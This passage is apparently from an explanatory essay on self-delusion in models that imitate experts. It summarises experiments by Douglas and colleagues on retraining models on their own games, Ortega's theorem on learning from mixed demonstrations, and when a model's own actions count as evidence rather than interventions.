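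This method needs an expert available during training. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to do the same with recordings alone. If the model opens box 2 in a recording where the expert opened box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 can't replace it because the prize was in a different place, so more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help.

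Douglas and colleagues showed that a model can also recover by training on its own behaviour. In their test, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The first ten settings are always the same and the last five vary. The model first learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it expected the lock to open whenever it had set the last five switches. They then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled. Their measure of self-delusion, which compares the model's forecasts of success with the truth, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

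Training on its own games raised the model's success rate at opening the lock only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it couldn't learn the rest of the code from those games. But it kept what it had learned from the experts, whereas a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

Training a model on its own behaviour also corrects a related error, in which the model chooses as if someone less competent will make its later moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, so a model that imitates the winners starts with a diamond one time in three. Yet if it starts with a diamond, it picks two more, because every winner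 who started that way did.

If the model trains on its own winning games, it learns that it always wins after starting with a diamond. The odds of it starting with a diamond double with each round of training, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training leads to an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process with a win-or-lose reward at the end, provided the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. These games are small and artificial, and Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models.

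Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, combines a joint model with the rule against learning from one's own actions. Each hypothesis predicts both actions and observations, but only observations change its probability. To justify the rule, he imagines two programs that predict the same responses from the world and differ only in what they would do. Those responses can't be evidence for one program over the other. If the agent counted its own actions as evidence, it would increasingly favour whichever program happened to predict them.

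Under this rule, an agent can't learn from its own actions, so it needs another way to find out how it should act. Ortega's agent learns from demonstrations. At each point where an action is due, something like a coin toss determines whether the world demonstrates the action or the agent has to supply it. The agent must not be able to tell in advance which will happen, or it might learn a pattern that it applies only to demonstrations.

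Under these conditions, Ortega proves a limit on the expected total divergence between the agent's actions and the ones the world would have demonstrated. If the true world has prior probability w and the odds that the agent has to act are never more than r to 1, the limit is r × ln(1/w). For example, if w is 2⁻²⁰ and the agent has to act half the time, r is 1 and the limit is about 14. If the demonstrations follow a definite rule, the expected number of times the agent breaks it is then at most about 14, however long it runs. The agent needs demonstrations mixed into its own experience, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of learning from an archive.

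### Whose choices the model describes

An agent's action is good evidence about a hidden fact if the agent's model correctly describes how the agent chooses. The twin's model is correct in this way, because the other player's action comes from the same program as the twin's own. The model of the prize expert is wrong because every universe in it contains someone who knows where the prize is, while the agent actually choosing doesn't know.

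Learning from one's own actions is less dangerous if the true universe is among the hypotheses. Suppose the model in the box game gives probability 0.5 to being informed, like the expert, and 0.5 to choosing blindly. Before it opens its first box, its forecast of finding the prize is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is still too high. But an informed player never finds a frog, so the first frog rules out that hypothesis, and the model then correctly forecasts 0.5. It could not recover if its first mistake were fatal.

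Treating actions as interventions is right if nothing links the agent's choice to the hidden fact except what the agent has already observed. This condition holds for a model that picks a box at random, but not for the twins, whose choices always match. A twin that follows Ortega's rule thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate whatever it does. If it expects cooperation, it therefore expects to get 5 by defecting, which never happens. Causal decision theorists would accept this.

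The two approaches agree in many tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion can occur only if a hidden fact influences both the expert's actions and the results. It is also negligible if the observations reveal the hidden fact, as they would if the model could see into the boxes.

The same system may have to treat some of its outputs as evidence and others as interventions. Suppose a language model negotiates with a copy of itself over who will review a paper. Its decision to cooperate is evidence about what the copy will decide, but its guess that Maxwell wrote the paper isn't evidence that he did.
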